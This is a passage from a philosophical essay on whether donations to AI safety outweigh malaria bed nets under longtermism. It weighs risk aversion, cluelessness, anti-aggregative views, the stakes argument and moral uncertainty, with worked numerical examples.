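If the small donor applies this rule to the effects of the gift, the one in ten billion chance gets a weight of 10^-20. With 10^14 lives at stake, the gift to AI safety is worth a millionth of a life, and the nets are worth almost two million times as much. But with Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 lives, the gift to AI safety is again worth 10,000 lives. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a rule of this kind remains reckless unless value has an upper limit, because a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero.

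An altruist might instead be cautious about how the world turns out, whoever brings it about. Extinction is then the worst outcome and survival is the improvement, so caution favours AI safety for the same reason that it favours insurance. When the probability of survival, *p*, is already 99.9%, *p*² rises about twice as fast as *p*. A small reduction in risk therefore counts for about twice as much as it does in expected value, and the $10,000 gift is worth about 20,000 lives.

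This changes if survival could be worse than extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used Buchak's rule to argue that a sufficiently risk-averse altruist might prefer extinction to come sooner. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40. Its risk-weighted value under Buchak's rule, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly worse than extinction.

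The result depends on a high chance of a terrible future. If the good future is 90% likely, survival is worth 62 under the same rule. The donor may also have better options than preventing or hastening extinction. Raising the chance of the good future from 70% to 80% increases the value of survival from −2 to 28, so a cautious pessimist has a strong reason to improve the values of AI systems and the institutions that control them.

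Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a long series of moral decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time, because good and bad luck tend to balance out. This is persuasive for a charity that makes thousands of similar grants, but less so for extinction, where a single failure could outweigh every other decision in the series.

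### One donor and a whole society

Many published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are several per cent, and most are too high to call the possibility remote. If the risk is 5% and spending a billion dollars removes a hundredth of it, the spending has a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Even one in 100,000 is ten times the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt on such a drive. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that the worry about tiny probabilities has little force against spending by a whole society. They admit that the case is less clear for an individual whose gift changes the risk by one in ten billion.

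Applying the same cut-off to individuals and to society can produce opposite answers. Suppose everyone ignores chances below one in a million. If 100,000 people have $10,000 each, each person's effect on extinction risk falls below the cut-off, so they all buy malaria nets and together save about 180,000 lives. A foundation that spent the same billion dollars on AI safety would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. That chance is above the cut-off, so with 10^14 lives at stake, the foundation should fund AI safety. The money and its effects are identical in the two cases, so it is hard to see why the number of donors should matter.

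Most people do not dismiss voting because a single vote is unlikely to decide an election. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth $10,000 to the public in expectation, although it will almost certainly change nothing. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to reject mainstream longtermist projects because they are unlikely to make a difference without also rejecting voting, seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors. But he also considers it naive to insist that preventing extinction would come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

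The comparison with voting is imperfect because votes taken together are certain to decide an election, whereas all the money spent on AI safety might make no difference. The case for giving depends on how much the whole effort could achieve. If it cuts a 5% extinction risk by a tenth, it has a one in 200 chance of saving humanity, and each donor can claim a share of that. The same argument doesn't work for Pascal's mugger. A million victims who pay him are no more likely than one to receive their happy days, because their chances depend on whether he has magic powers, which more money doesn't affect.

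### The chance of a vast future

The largest estimates of future lives are open to the same kind of doubt as the mugger's promise. More donations can raise the chance of preventing a catastrophe, but they do not make it more likely that people could fill the Solar System if they survived. The table shows these two chances separately. Its first row takes the prospect of future lives on Earth as given.

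| Expected future lives | Credence in the scenario behind them | Chance that $10,000 secures it | Chance that $1 billion secures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Earth only, taken as given | 10^-10 | 10^-5 |
| 10^24 | 1 in 1,000 that people fill the Solar System | 10^-13 | 10^-8 |
| 10^18 | 1 in 1 billion that people fill the Solar System | 10^-19 | 10^-14 |
| 10^24 | 1 in 1 trillion that people fill the Milky Way | 10^-22 | 10^-17 |

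The chance of securing one of these futures cannot exceed the chance that it is possible, however many people contribute. Two people can therefore agree on 10^24 expected lives and still be making very different bets, as the second and last rows show.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. This is plausible if the cut-off applies to the probability that people's combined efforts make a difference and to the probability of each kind of future. Someone who ignores credences below one in a million must give up the last two rows of the table but can keep the first two.

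## Whether we can know enough to act on the far future

A gift to AI safety can do thousands of times as much good as bed nets only if it changes the distant future in a direction the donor can foresee. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years out, and nobody seems to have records of forecasts that go back far enough to test predictions over centuries. The gift's effect also might not last, the reasons for expecting good and harm might be impossible to weigh against each other, or the most important consequence might be one that nobody has thought of.

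### Whether a gain in survival lasts

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models the fading of effects with a formula:

gain = *p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *p* is the increase in the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and *v*(*t*) is how much better the world is at time *t* if one does. The rate *r* covers two kinds of event that would cancel the gain, a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation and the rise of another civilisation, from Earth or elsewhere, that would have replaced ours had ours died out. The factor e^(−*rt*) is the chance that neither has happened by time *t*.

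Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health, which he assumes would provide 10,000 healthy years of life. He chooses a very low value for *p*, the amount by which the $1 million would raise humanity's chance of survival. He supposes that humanity could raise that chance by at least one percentage point if everyone worked only on this for a thousand years. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so he sets *p* at 2 × 10^-14. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety implies 10^-8 for the same sum, 500,000 times as high.

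The table shows the good done by the risk reduction divided by the good done by the health spending. The last column applies Tarsney's Earth-only formula to the higher *p*, assuming that a reduction in this century's risk carries through to the end of the thousand years.

| Average time between cancelling events | Space settlement, Tarsney's *p* | Earth only, Tarsney's *p* | Earth only, *p* = 10^-8 |
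|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 6 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 | 60 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 | 600 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 | 6,000 |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 | 600,000 |

With Tarsney's *p*, risk reduction is the better use of resources if people settle space and cancelling events come less often than once every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, the events must come less often than once every 83 million years, and a new intelligent species might evolve more often than that. With the higher *p*, risk reduction is better even if people stay on Earth, as long as the events come no more than once every 170 years. For it to be a thousand times better, they must come no more than about once every 170,000 years.

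Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about these inputs. He thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a one in 1,000 chance to space settlement or, if it happens, less than a one in 1,000 chance that events that would cancel the effect are as rare as one per million years. With those two credences, risk reduction has 47 times the expected value of the alternative, even with his tiny *p*. Adding a one in a million credence that settlers use whole stars to power digital minds raises that ratio to about 160 billion. Nearly all of this advantage depends on a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a trillion. A referee suggested that the chance of such a civilisation might be as low as 10^-1000, which Tarsney considers overconfident. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds up even if effects fade over time, but perhaps only for people willing to act on minuscule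 probabilities.

The usual reply is that extinction, unlike most reforms, is permanent. Tarsney adds that a reform might have come later anyway, but he thinks a replacement civilisation would appear no more than about once in a million years. But this shows only that the loss from extinction would last. Later disasters could still undo the gain from preventing it, and *r* includes those too.

AI complicates the model further, because a takeover could leave an intelligent civilisation in place. The donor would then aim to keep good values in control, and how long they stay there depends on lock-in. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that survives but moves between good and terrible periods, so that its survival has an expected value near zero. He doubts that the good and the bad would balance that closely, but thinks the possibility deserves investigation.

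### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly changes when many other people make their journeys, which changes which children some of them conceive. Those children affect other people, and the effects continue for thousands of years. The good and bad effects won't just cancel out. If each of 100 independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total typically ends up about ten units from zero, and with a million effects, about a thousand units. So nobody can know whether helping her will turn out for the best.

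This is *simple cluelessness*, and Greaves thinks it is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might walking past, in parallel ways and with equal probability, so the unforeseeable effects do not change the difference in expected value between the two choices. James Lenman had objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours one over another. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. For a book of unknown colour, it gives red a probability of one half when the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but a lower one when they are a list of colours. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be sound, since medical statistics relies on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases, and argues that cluelessness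 is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

In *complex cluelessness*, we have specific reasons to expect an action to have good long-run effects, other specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety research is an example, since a method that prevents accidents may also make powerful systems easier to sell and deploy, as the training technique behind ChatGPT did. We can't assume by symmetry that these two effects balance, because one depends on how accidents happen and the other on how companies compete.

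### Two probabilities and no ranking

If the evidence doesn't support a single probability, a donor might use a range of probabilities. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) combines such a range with the *maximality rule*, under which a donor should prefer one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every probability in the range.

The billion-dollar safety programme in the earlier example either lowers extinction risk by one part in 100,000 or raises it by as much. If the donor can say only that the chance it helps is between 45% and 55%, the restricted estimate gives opposite answers at the two ends of that range.

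| Chance that the programme helps | Expected effect of AI safety | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 million lives gained | AI safety |
| 45% | 100 million lives lost | Nets |

Under the maximality rule, the donor may choose either the programme or the nets. The programme ranks above the nets only if the whole range lies above about 50.009%. A larger future population does not help, because it increases the loss at one end of the range as much as the gain at the other. Cluelessness therefore differs from most objections to dominance, which a high enough population estimate can outweigh.

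If the range runs from 51% to 55%, AI safety does between 110 and 550 times as much good as the nets. The donor can then rank AI safety above the nets, but can be sure only that it does at least 110 times as much good.

Mogensen admits there is no proof that a reasonable person's range must be wide enough to prevent a ranking, and he appeals to intuition instead. The maximality rule also has a known flaw. One bet pays $15 if a proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a $5 profit, but the rule allows someone whose probability for the proposition runs from 30% to 70% to refuse both. A stricter rule judges each option by the worst expected value in its range. In the table's example, this rule would require the donor to buy nets, but Mogensen thinks being rational doesn't require such pessimism.

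Greaves points out that decisions about careers, children and war involve the same kind of opposed reasons, and that most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should be equally relaxed, but being comfortable with an arbitrary choice doesn't make one option thousands of times better than the other.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that a donor who cares about the whole future cannot even list the relevant considerations. A description such as "AI takes over" covers futures too different to share a definite value, and other futures have not occurred to anyone. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might have funded faster progress towards superintelligence to protect against other disasters.

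DiGiovanni proposes evaluating each strategy under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details, which gives a range of expected values. If neither of two strategies is better under every one of these ways, an impartial altruist should suspend judgement about which to prefer. He thinks this applies to any pair of strategies, including work on AI risk and doing nothing. He doesn't say that safety work is harmful, or that people who have other reasons to do it should stop.

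Greaves and MacAskill see no fundamental difference between unawareness and ordinary uncertainty. MacAskill has also argued that since nobody knows whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance, people should expect them to cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that the ideas people have had are a biased sample of the possibilities, and that each new discovery should change what they expect of the ideas still missing. These are good reasons to doubt that unknown effects cancel exactly, but weaker reasons to think that the remaining range must always include both benefit and harm, as the argument requires.

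The argument could also undermine everyday decisions, since nobody foresees all of their consequences either. DiGiovanni answers that people can trust their judgement where they understand how things work and have succeeded in similar cases. Treating a headache meets that standard, and he thinks improving the whole future falls far short of it. It is harder to say where the line between the two falls.

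### Research, robust actions and hedging

One response to ignorance is to pay for research first. Suppose a $10 million study can test whether the safety programme helps or harms, and is right 60% of the time whichever is true. A donor who funds the programme only after a favourable result gains about 50 million lives in expectation at the 45% end of the range and 150 million at the 55% end. The combined plan then beats the nets by at least 275 times. But if the study is right less than 55% of the time, the plan does harm in expectation at the 45% end. Nobody can check the study's accuracy against outcomes thousands of years away, so the donor may be just as unsure about the study as about the programme. The study might also have unforeseen effects.

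Another response is to choose robust actions, which look good under every view the donor takes seriously. A robust action lets the donor rank the options again, though its guaranteed advantage may be small. If a billion dollars lowers the risk by at least one part in 100 million on every view, it saves at least a million lives, or between five and six times as many as the nets. DiGiovanni would add that an action can seem robust only because nobody has yet found the consideration against it.

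In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) describe an online competition that drew 76 essays critiquing his argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that a mixture of uncertain options can beat a third option under every probability in the range. Suppose safety work inside AI companies gains 100 million lives at one end of the range and loses 50 million at the other, while campaigning for a pause does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gains 25 million lives in expectation at both ends. That is about 140 times the nets' direct benefits, even though neither AI project ranks above the nets by itself. Splitting the money evenly would work equally well if returns were proportional to spending.

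This is a strong reply if the donor can identify projects that fail in opposite circumstances and gain more than they lose. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that people can reliably identify the options that Thornley's method rules out. An unforeseen problem could also damage both projects at once.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that the maximality rule discards a ranking if it fails under even one of the probabilities considered. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A project whose effect lies between 50 million lives lost and 150 million gained scores about 0.5 against the nets, and a score above 1 would mean that the ranges did not overlap. The score of 0.5 favours the project, but it measures how well supported that preference is, not how much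 more good the project does. Clifton replied that the edges of such ranges are too vague for the formula to guide choices.

The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The judges included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, so the verdict is hardly an independent test of the argument.

### Acting on a best guess

A person could also keep a single probability and act on it, even if new evidence could easily shift it. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats cluelessness as this kind of fragility in our credences. If the donor's best guess is that the programme has a 51% chance of helping, the programme saves 20 million lives in expectation, about 110 times as many as the nets. For it to save a thousand times as many, the guess would have to be at least 59%.

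Those figures use the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives. With 10^18 lives at stake, a guess of 50.1% that AI safety work does more good than harm puts it more than 100,000 times ahead, while a guess of 49.9% makes it disastrous. Using a single best guess therefore easily restores dominance, but only if people can tell 50.1% from 49.9%. Lewis argues that judgements slightly better than chance are enough. DiGiovanni replies that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence that people can make such judgements about the far future.

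### Whether nets escape the doubt

Saving a child's life also has unknown long-run effects. Greaves and Mogensen both discuss the effects on population. Parents may have fewer children when more of them survive, but studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population might strain the environment or produce more inventors. Outside funding for health care might weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

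On the restricted estimate, a one-in-550-million change in the probability of extinction matters as much as the 180,000 lives that a billion dollars' worth of nets would save. Saving those lives would increase the world's population by about one part in 45,000. If extinction risk is 1% and rises or falls by the same proportion, it changes by about one in 4.5 million, over a hundred times the change needed to equal the nets' direct benefit. Nobody knows whether risk responds to population in this way, but even a far weaker response could outweigh that benefit. Cluelessness about total consequences therefore gives the donor no reason to switch from AI safety to nets.

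A theory called *bracketing* tries to avoid this result by basing decisions on the consequences people are not clueless about. In one version, the donor considers how each choice affects each person and sets aside anyone for whom this is unclear. That seems to favour nets, because the children they protect clearly benefit. But DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing will settle the matter, since nets also seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we don't know how those effects balance out.

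The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on each experience it grants to a critically ill child, more than GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Yet Mogensen accepts that, on his assumptions, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. Many people will take this as evidence that one of his assumptions is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that intuition is no guide to the sum of all consequences. He may be right, but the conviction that a child's life matters more than a treat may be about what we owe to the child rather than about that sum.

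## Whether the best outcome is also a duty

Someone could accept that a billion dollars does thousands of times as much good in AI safety as in bed nets and still deny that a donor has to fund AI safety. Most people separate the best outcome from the right act in at least two ways. A *side-constraint* forbids certain acts even when they would do more good, so a surgeon may not kill one patient to give the organs to five others. A *prerogative* lets people give their own lives extra weight, so parents may pay for a child's education when the same money would save several strangers.

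### The stakes argument

Greaves and MacAskill try to get from value to duty without assuming that only consequences matter. Their argument has two premises:

1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the prerogatives involved are comparatively minor, a person ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today, such as where to give and which career to choose, meet all three conditions.

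People therefore ought to choose near-best options in these decisions. If strong longtermism is right about value, those are the options near-best for the far future. "Ought" here depends on what the donor has reason to believe at the time, so a donor who funds AI safety can act rightly even if the money achieves nothing.

The first premise is fairly modest. It allows for absolute rules, such as a ban on torture or a permission to save one's own child whatever the harm to others. It requires only that lesser permissions no longer hold when enough is at stake. Hardly anyone agrees with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, family life and some of their own safety.

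The argument is strongest for donors who have already decided how much to give. Moving their money from bed nets to AI safety requires little extra sacrifice and doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights. The condition about stakes is less secure. Greaves and MacAskill say it holds at least on their main and low population estimates, which put AI safety at least tens of millions of times ahead of nets. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, cautious figures elsewhere in the calculation can shrink the lead to a factor of a few dozen or less. A fourfold lead, for example, is a reason to prefer AI safety, but it hardly makes the stakes high enough to override the ordinary permission to choose a less effective cause.

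### Many small claims against one large one

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen finds the phrase "high stakes" ambiguous. If it means stakes high enough to override constraints and prerogatives, the first premise is true by definition and gives no guidance. If it means only that a lot of value is at stake, there seem to be counterexamples. In one from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think they should free him however many viewers are watching.

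One reply is that no amount of viewing pleasure is worth more than Jones's relief, so freeing him is also the best outcome. Mogensen answers that it is better to relieve a large group from pain slightly milder than Jones's than to relieve Jones, better still to relieve a larger group from slightly milder pain, and so on down to annoyed football fans. If each step is an improvement, sparing enough fans is better than freeing Jones. This doesn't prove that rescuers ought to leave him there, because there are independent reasons to think that "ought to do this rather than that" does not carry over from the single steps to the whole chain. Mogensen adds that the premise fails even if freeing Jones is only permissible.

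Views that protect Jones limit *aggregation*, the adding together of different people's gains and losses. Fully non-aggregative views always favor the strongest individual claim. On partially aggregative views, weaker claims add up only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest one. Ten people facing paralysis can then outweigh one facing death, but no number of people facing headaches can.

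*Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen 2022) uses two cases to show how longtermism conflicts with views that limit aggregation. Lisa could spend $1 million on saving one person's life now or on setting up a foundation that treats minor ailments for centuries and helps at least a million people. Sarah could give $1 million to about a thousand very poor households or to AI research that has a tiny chance of greatly improving a vast number of future lives. Longtermism favours the foundation and the research because it adds up benefits across everyone they might reach. Views that limit aggregation favour saving the dying person and, on Heikkinen's reading, giving to the poor households.

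Heikkinen thinks preventing extinction combines both problems. Being born into a decent life may be a benefit, but it seems a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, so humanity's survival, like Lisa's foundation, would provide moderate benefits for a very long time. Any single project is also very unlikely to be what saves humanity, as in Sarah's case.

Each individual has only a weak claim to a $10,000 gift to AI safety. If the gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, nobody alive gains more than a one in ten billion chance of escaping death. Any particular future person gains even less, because that person will almost certainly never be born even if humanity survives. The gift saves 10,000 lives in expectation because an enormous number of people each get one of these tiny chances. If the donor buys bed nets instead, no individual loses more than a tiny chance of benefiting.

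### Claims before and after the risk resolves

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a philanthropist who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. This would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

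The claims on each side can be measured in two ways. Measured *ex ante*, before the risk resolves, a person's claim depends on how much the project improves that person's own prospects. Each patient goes from near-certain death to near-certain survival, while each citizen's risk falls by one in two million. To test whether many such small claims can together outweigh large ones, Curran asks whether someone could refuse to save a life in order to avoid the smaller harm. A man who sees a child choking across the road should cross to help, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car. If his own tiny risk cannot count against saving the child, Curran argues, the tiny risks to the 100 million citizens cannot count against saving the patients.

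Judged *after* the risk resolves (*ex post*), the claims belong to whoever would turn out to be a victim. An AI catastrophe kills everyone in the country or no one, so the philanthropist can be almost sure that no one else will die because the patients were saved. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million possible complaints by the tiny change in the chance of catastrophe, and finds them too weak to compete with the patients' claims. The case for the research would be stronger if each citizen faced a separate one-in-a-million risk. About 100 citizens would then die without the research and about 50 with it, so the philanthropist could tell the patients that 50 other people would otherwise have died.

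The donor's choice is less clear than the philanthropist's because nets also give many people a small chance each of being saved. GiveWell's Congo grant should avert about one death for every 690 additional nets. If two people sleep under each net, each gains on average about a one in 1,400 chance of being saved. The table compares individual claims, assuming that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk from AI.

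| Use of the billion | Each person's claim, judged before | Each victim's claim, judged after |
|---|---|---|
| Treating people who are certain to die otherwise | Near-certain rescue | Near-certain rescue |
| Nets | 1 in 1,400 | Near-certain rescue |
| AI safety, 10% risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI safety, 0.1% risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Nets do much better in the last column because large numbers of people would almost certainly die of malaria without them. Judged beforehand, the claims for nets are about 70 times as strong as those for AI safety if the risk is 0.1%, but slightly weaker if it is 10%. Curran argues that a high starting risk makes no difference because we can rarely change the far future by more than a tiny amount. That is doubtful when the people at risk are alive now and the danger may be only years away. But if the billion removes only 0.12% of a 10% risk,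 each person gains about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being saved, and the claims for nets are stronger again.

Curran also considers deciding which claims are strong enough to count before discounting them for probability. A possible death from AI would then count as a death, and 100 million of them would outweigh ten. But tiny risks would also block many ordinary projects. An airline could not fly over an island with one inhabitant to save millions of passengers time, because a plane might fall on that person, and on this view no amount of convenience can outweigh a death.

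Judging claims beforehand also has a serious problem, because taken alone it would have us save one identified person instead of any number of people whose names we don't know. Heikkinen follows Frick in treating individual claims as only one part of what makes an act right. To keep the verdict in favor of the poor households plausible, Heikkinen stipulates that the AI research does more good in expectation, but not overwhelmingly more. Defenders of dominance have a much larger difference in mind. If AI safety does 5,500 times as much good as nets, someone with this mixed view could put the larger total ahead of individual claims.

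Greaves and MacAskill reply to all of these views with examples of everyday duties. A Briton who fought in the Second World War, or a citizen who votes, gives each other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet in at least some such cases there is a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can create duties when nothing more serious competes with them, but that someone who could vote only by leaving a stranger to die should not vote. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

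The better reply may be that limits on aggregation rule out too much. Curran accepts that they would probably also make many existing efforts to reduce the risk of natural disasters wrong whenever the money could save identifiable people instead. Curran still thinks a plausible theory should at least permit such work, but suggests that no theory may be able to permit it while also protecting one person from being outweighed by a great many trivial claims.

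### Debts and duties of justice

Spending money on AI safety is not generous if the money is owed to someone else. For example, a government that owes a billion dollars to communities it has displaced does not have that money to give away.

Other unpaid debts may be larger and older. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that anti-racist and Indigenous movements are responding to lasting structural injustice and the absence of reparations, and that climate change most harms groups that past injustice left vulnerable. If rich countries and people owe reparations, they have less money available for charity, but the debt does not change which use of the remaining money does the most good.

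Other people believe that the worst off have a claim on charitable money. *High risk, low reward* notes that some readers may think it impermissible, not just less admirable, to move resources from work on racial injustice or global poverty to the far future. How much this matters depends on the form of the duty. If helping the worst off counts for a hundred times as much, AI safety's 5,500-fold lead falls to 55-fold. If the duty reserves a fixed share of the budget for the worst off, AI safety can take only the rest. If the duty has absolute priority until poverty ends, AI safety gets nothing until then, and nor does most other work to prevent future disasters, even though many of those disasters would hit the poor hardest.

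Crary also warns that longtermist reasoning could justify almost any means, including killing millions of people in the near term. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument supports atrocities. They think constraints against serious wrongs are absolute or close to it, and that there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror, for example. The appeal to constraints is the more reliable reply, since people who commit atrocities usually believe they have no alternative.

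### Freedom to choose a cause

Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise of the stakes argument in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. The online essay *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes and criticises her chapter. Unruh argues that people must help others often enough, but have no general duty to do whatever helps most, even when it would require little sacrifice. Their commitments and relationships can shape whom they help, so a donor who has worked on malaria for twenty years could keep buying bed nets without needing an excuse.

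The essay replies with a case in which pressing a button would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would be indecent for someone with a finger already on the button to refuse to press it because their personal cause is music. It may be permissible to press a second button that supports the arts instead, but not if the first would prevent a genocide. So the freedom to favour a personal cause seems to shrink as the stakes rise.

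This is a strong objection to unlimited freedom, but it is weaker against the donor who buys nets. That donor gives up a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and saves about 180,000 lives, whereas someone who refuses to press the lifeguard button gives up a certain rescue.

The essay also argues that duty is the wrong standard. Good people want to act well, not just avoid wrongdoing, so they will care which use of their money does more good even if nobody could blame them for choosing the other. Unruh anticipated this point and doubts that the size of the future makes much difference once helping either generation goes beyond duty. But the size of the future can matter a great deal to a donor who wants to do more than the minimum, and the stakes argument is strong advice for that donor even if it doesn't establish a duty.

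### How much morality can demand

The objection that consequentialism demands too much is usually made about poverty. The $5 someone spends on a coffee would save about a thousandth of a life if it bought bed nets instead. Spent on AI safety, it would save five lives on the restricted estimate, or 50 billion if 10^24 future lives are at stake. If ordinary pleasures already seem hard to justify when the money could relieve poverty, they seem much harder to justify on these estimates.

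*High risk, low reward* suggests that consequentialism may demand less than it seems to, because reducing extinction risk and saving for later generations both do less good if the risk stays high. At a constant 20% per century, AI safety saves a life for about $2,000, so the price of the coffee would save a four-hundredth of a life. That is within a factor of three of what the same money would do if spent on nets, so consequentialism is then about as demanding as it was before anyone considered the far future. This does not hold if the danger soon passes.

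Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be a limit on the sacrifice morality can require, but they doubt that society is anywhere near it. Philanthropic spending on AI safety is only about 0.002% of world income, which is a good reason to think that a limit would leave room for more spending, though it does not show how much more. A limit on total giving is also compatible with dominance, which concerns how people should use whatever they give. Someone who owes only 10% of their income could still owe all of that 10% to AI safety.

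### Who controls the money

Crary's institutional critique targets the people and organisations that put these calculations into practice. Effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, compares separate projects by how much welfare they produce. Crary argues that this approach neglects the social structures that cause suffering, draws money away from movements that challenge those structures, and suits rich donors whose wealth depends on them. Private foundations can also shape public life with little democratic control, and the public helps pay for their choices through tax exemptions.

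Some of this has become more pressing since Crary wrote in 2023. Much of the money that may soon go to AI safety comes from stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the donors' ability to fund that work depends partly on the success of companies that build AI. These donors may be less willing to pay for campaigns that would stop or shrink those companies, even if such campaigns would reduce the risk most.

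Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have replied that effective altruists can evaluate social movements as well as medicines, using methods from sociology and political theory. Crary thinks this reply misses the problem. In her view, people cannot understand racism or colonial injustice from a detached standpoint that treats every gain in welfare alike, because they need to know the history of those who suffer.

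Crary is probably right that history can reveal harms that a cost-effectiveness estimate misses, but estimates may still be useful for some questions. Someone who doesn't want to add up welfare across generations can still ask whether an AI system might kill everyone and whether a safety test would detect the danger. Crary's critique also gives the donor no reason to choose bed nets, since it applies to effective altruism's health charities too. It supports spending more on public oversight of AI companies and letting voters make more of the decisions that large foundations now make.

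### When the moral theory itself is in doubt

A donor may not know which of these views to believe. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider someone who is unsure how to value populations. If there are many theories, even the most likely one may have only a 10% chance of being right, and following it could mean choosing an act that is 90% likely to be much worse than an alternative.

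Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and multiply the value each theory gives an act by the credence in that theory. Suppose the donor has a 10% credence in the total view and a 90% credence in a view that counts only people alive now. The two views agree about the value of saving a living person, so that can serve as the common unit. On both views, the nets save 180,000 lives. AI safety saves 82,000 living people on both, and another billion future lives on the total view. Its expected moral value is therefore:

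0.1 × 1,000,000,000 + 82,000 ≈ 100 million lives

AI safety comes out ahead by a factor of about 556, even though the donor is 90% confident in a view that favours nets. The next table repeats the calculation for other credences and a larger population.

| Credence in the total view | Multiple of nets, 10^14 future lives | Multiple of nets, 10^18 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 5,600 |
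| 1% | 56 | 560,000 |
| 10% | 556 | 5.6 million |

As populations grow, the total view or a similar one eventually determines the answer, even if the donor gives it only a tiny nonzero credence. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering" and think it may well happen with realistic population sizes.

The result depends on comparing value across theories, which is not always as easy as it is here. Greaves and Ord imagine a choice between four people with a wellbeing of 50 and sixteen people with a wellbeing of 25. The larger group's total is 200 units higher, but its average is 25 units lower. With equal credence in the total and average views, the larger group has the higher expected value, by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But nothing in the average view fixes the size of its unit. If all its values were multiplied by a million, the smaller group would have the higher expected value. Some philosophers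 conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, in which case this method cannot be used.

Expected moral value also gives great influence to theories that count survival as bad. If the donor has a 10% credence in the total view and a 9% credence in a view on which each future life is as bad as the total view says it is good, nearly all the future value cancels out, and AI safety's lead falls from 556 times to about 56 times. If the two credences are swapped, preventing extinction has enormous negative expected moral value.

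Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see overpowering as a reason to reject the method. They also limit their analysis to theories of value, so their calculation does not cover the separate doubt that it may be wrong to let an identified person die for a tiny chance of a larger good.

### Shares instead of a winner

Other methods prevent a theory from gaining influence merely because more is at stake under it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) discusses *variance voting*, which rescales theories so that their values vary by the same amount across the available options. If nets and AI safety are the only options, the size of each theory's preference no longer matters, and the option preferred by the theory with 90% credence wins over the one preferred by the theory with 10%.

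In a *moral parliament*, an idea associated with Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the donor's credence in it. Ten delegates out of a hundred would represent the total view. They would lose a simple vote on how to spend the whole billion, but if delegates can bargain, they might concede other questions in return for some money for AI safety. A donor can also divide the money directly between *worldviews*, which are sets of values together with assumptions about how the world works.

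| Method | Where the billion goes at 10% credence in the total view |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | All to nets |
| Variance voting | All to nets |
| Expected moral value | All to AI safety |
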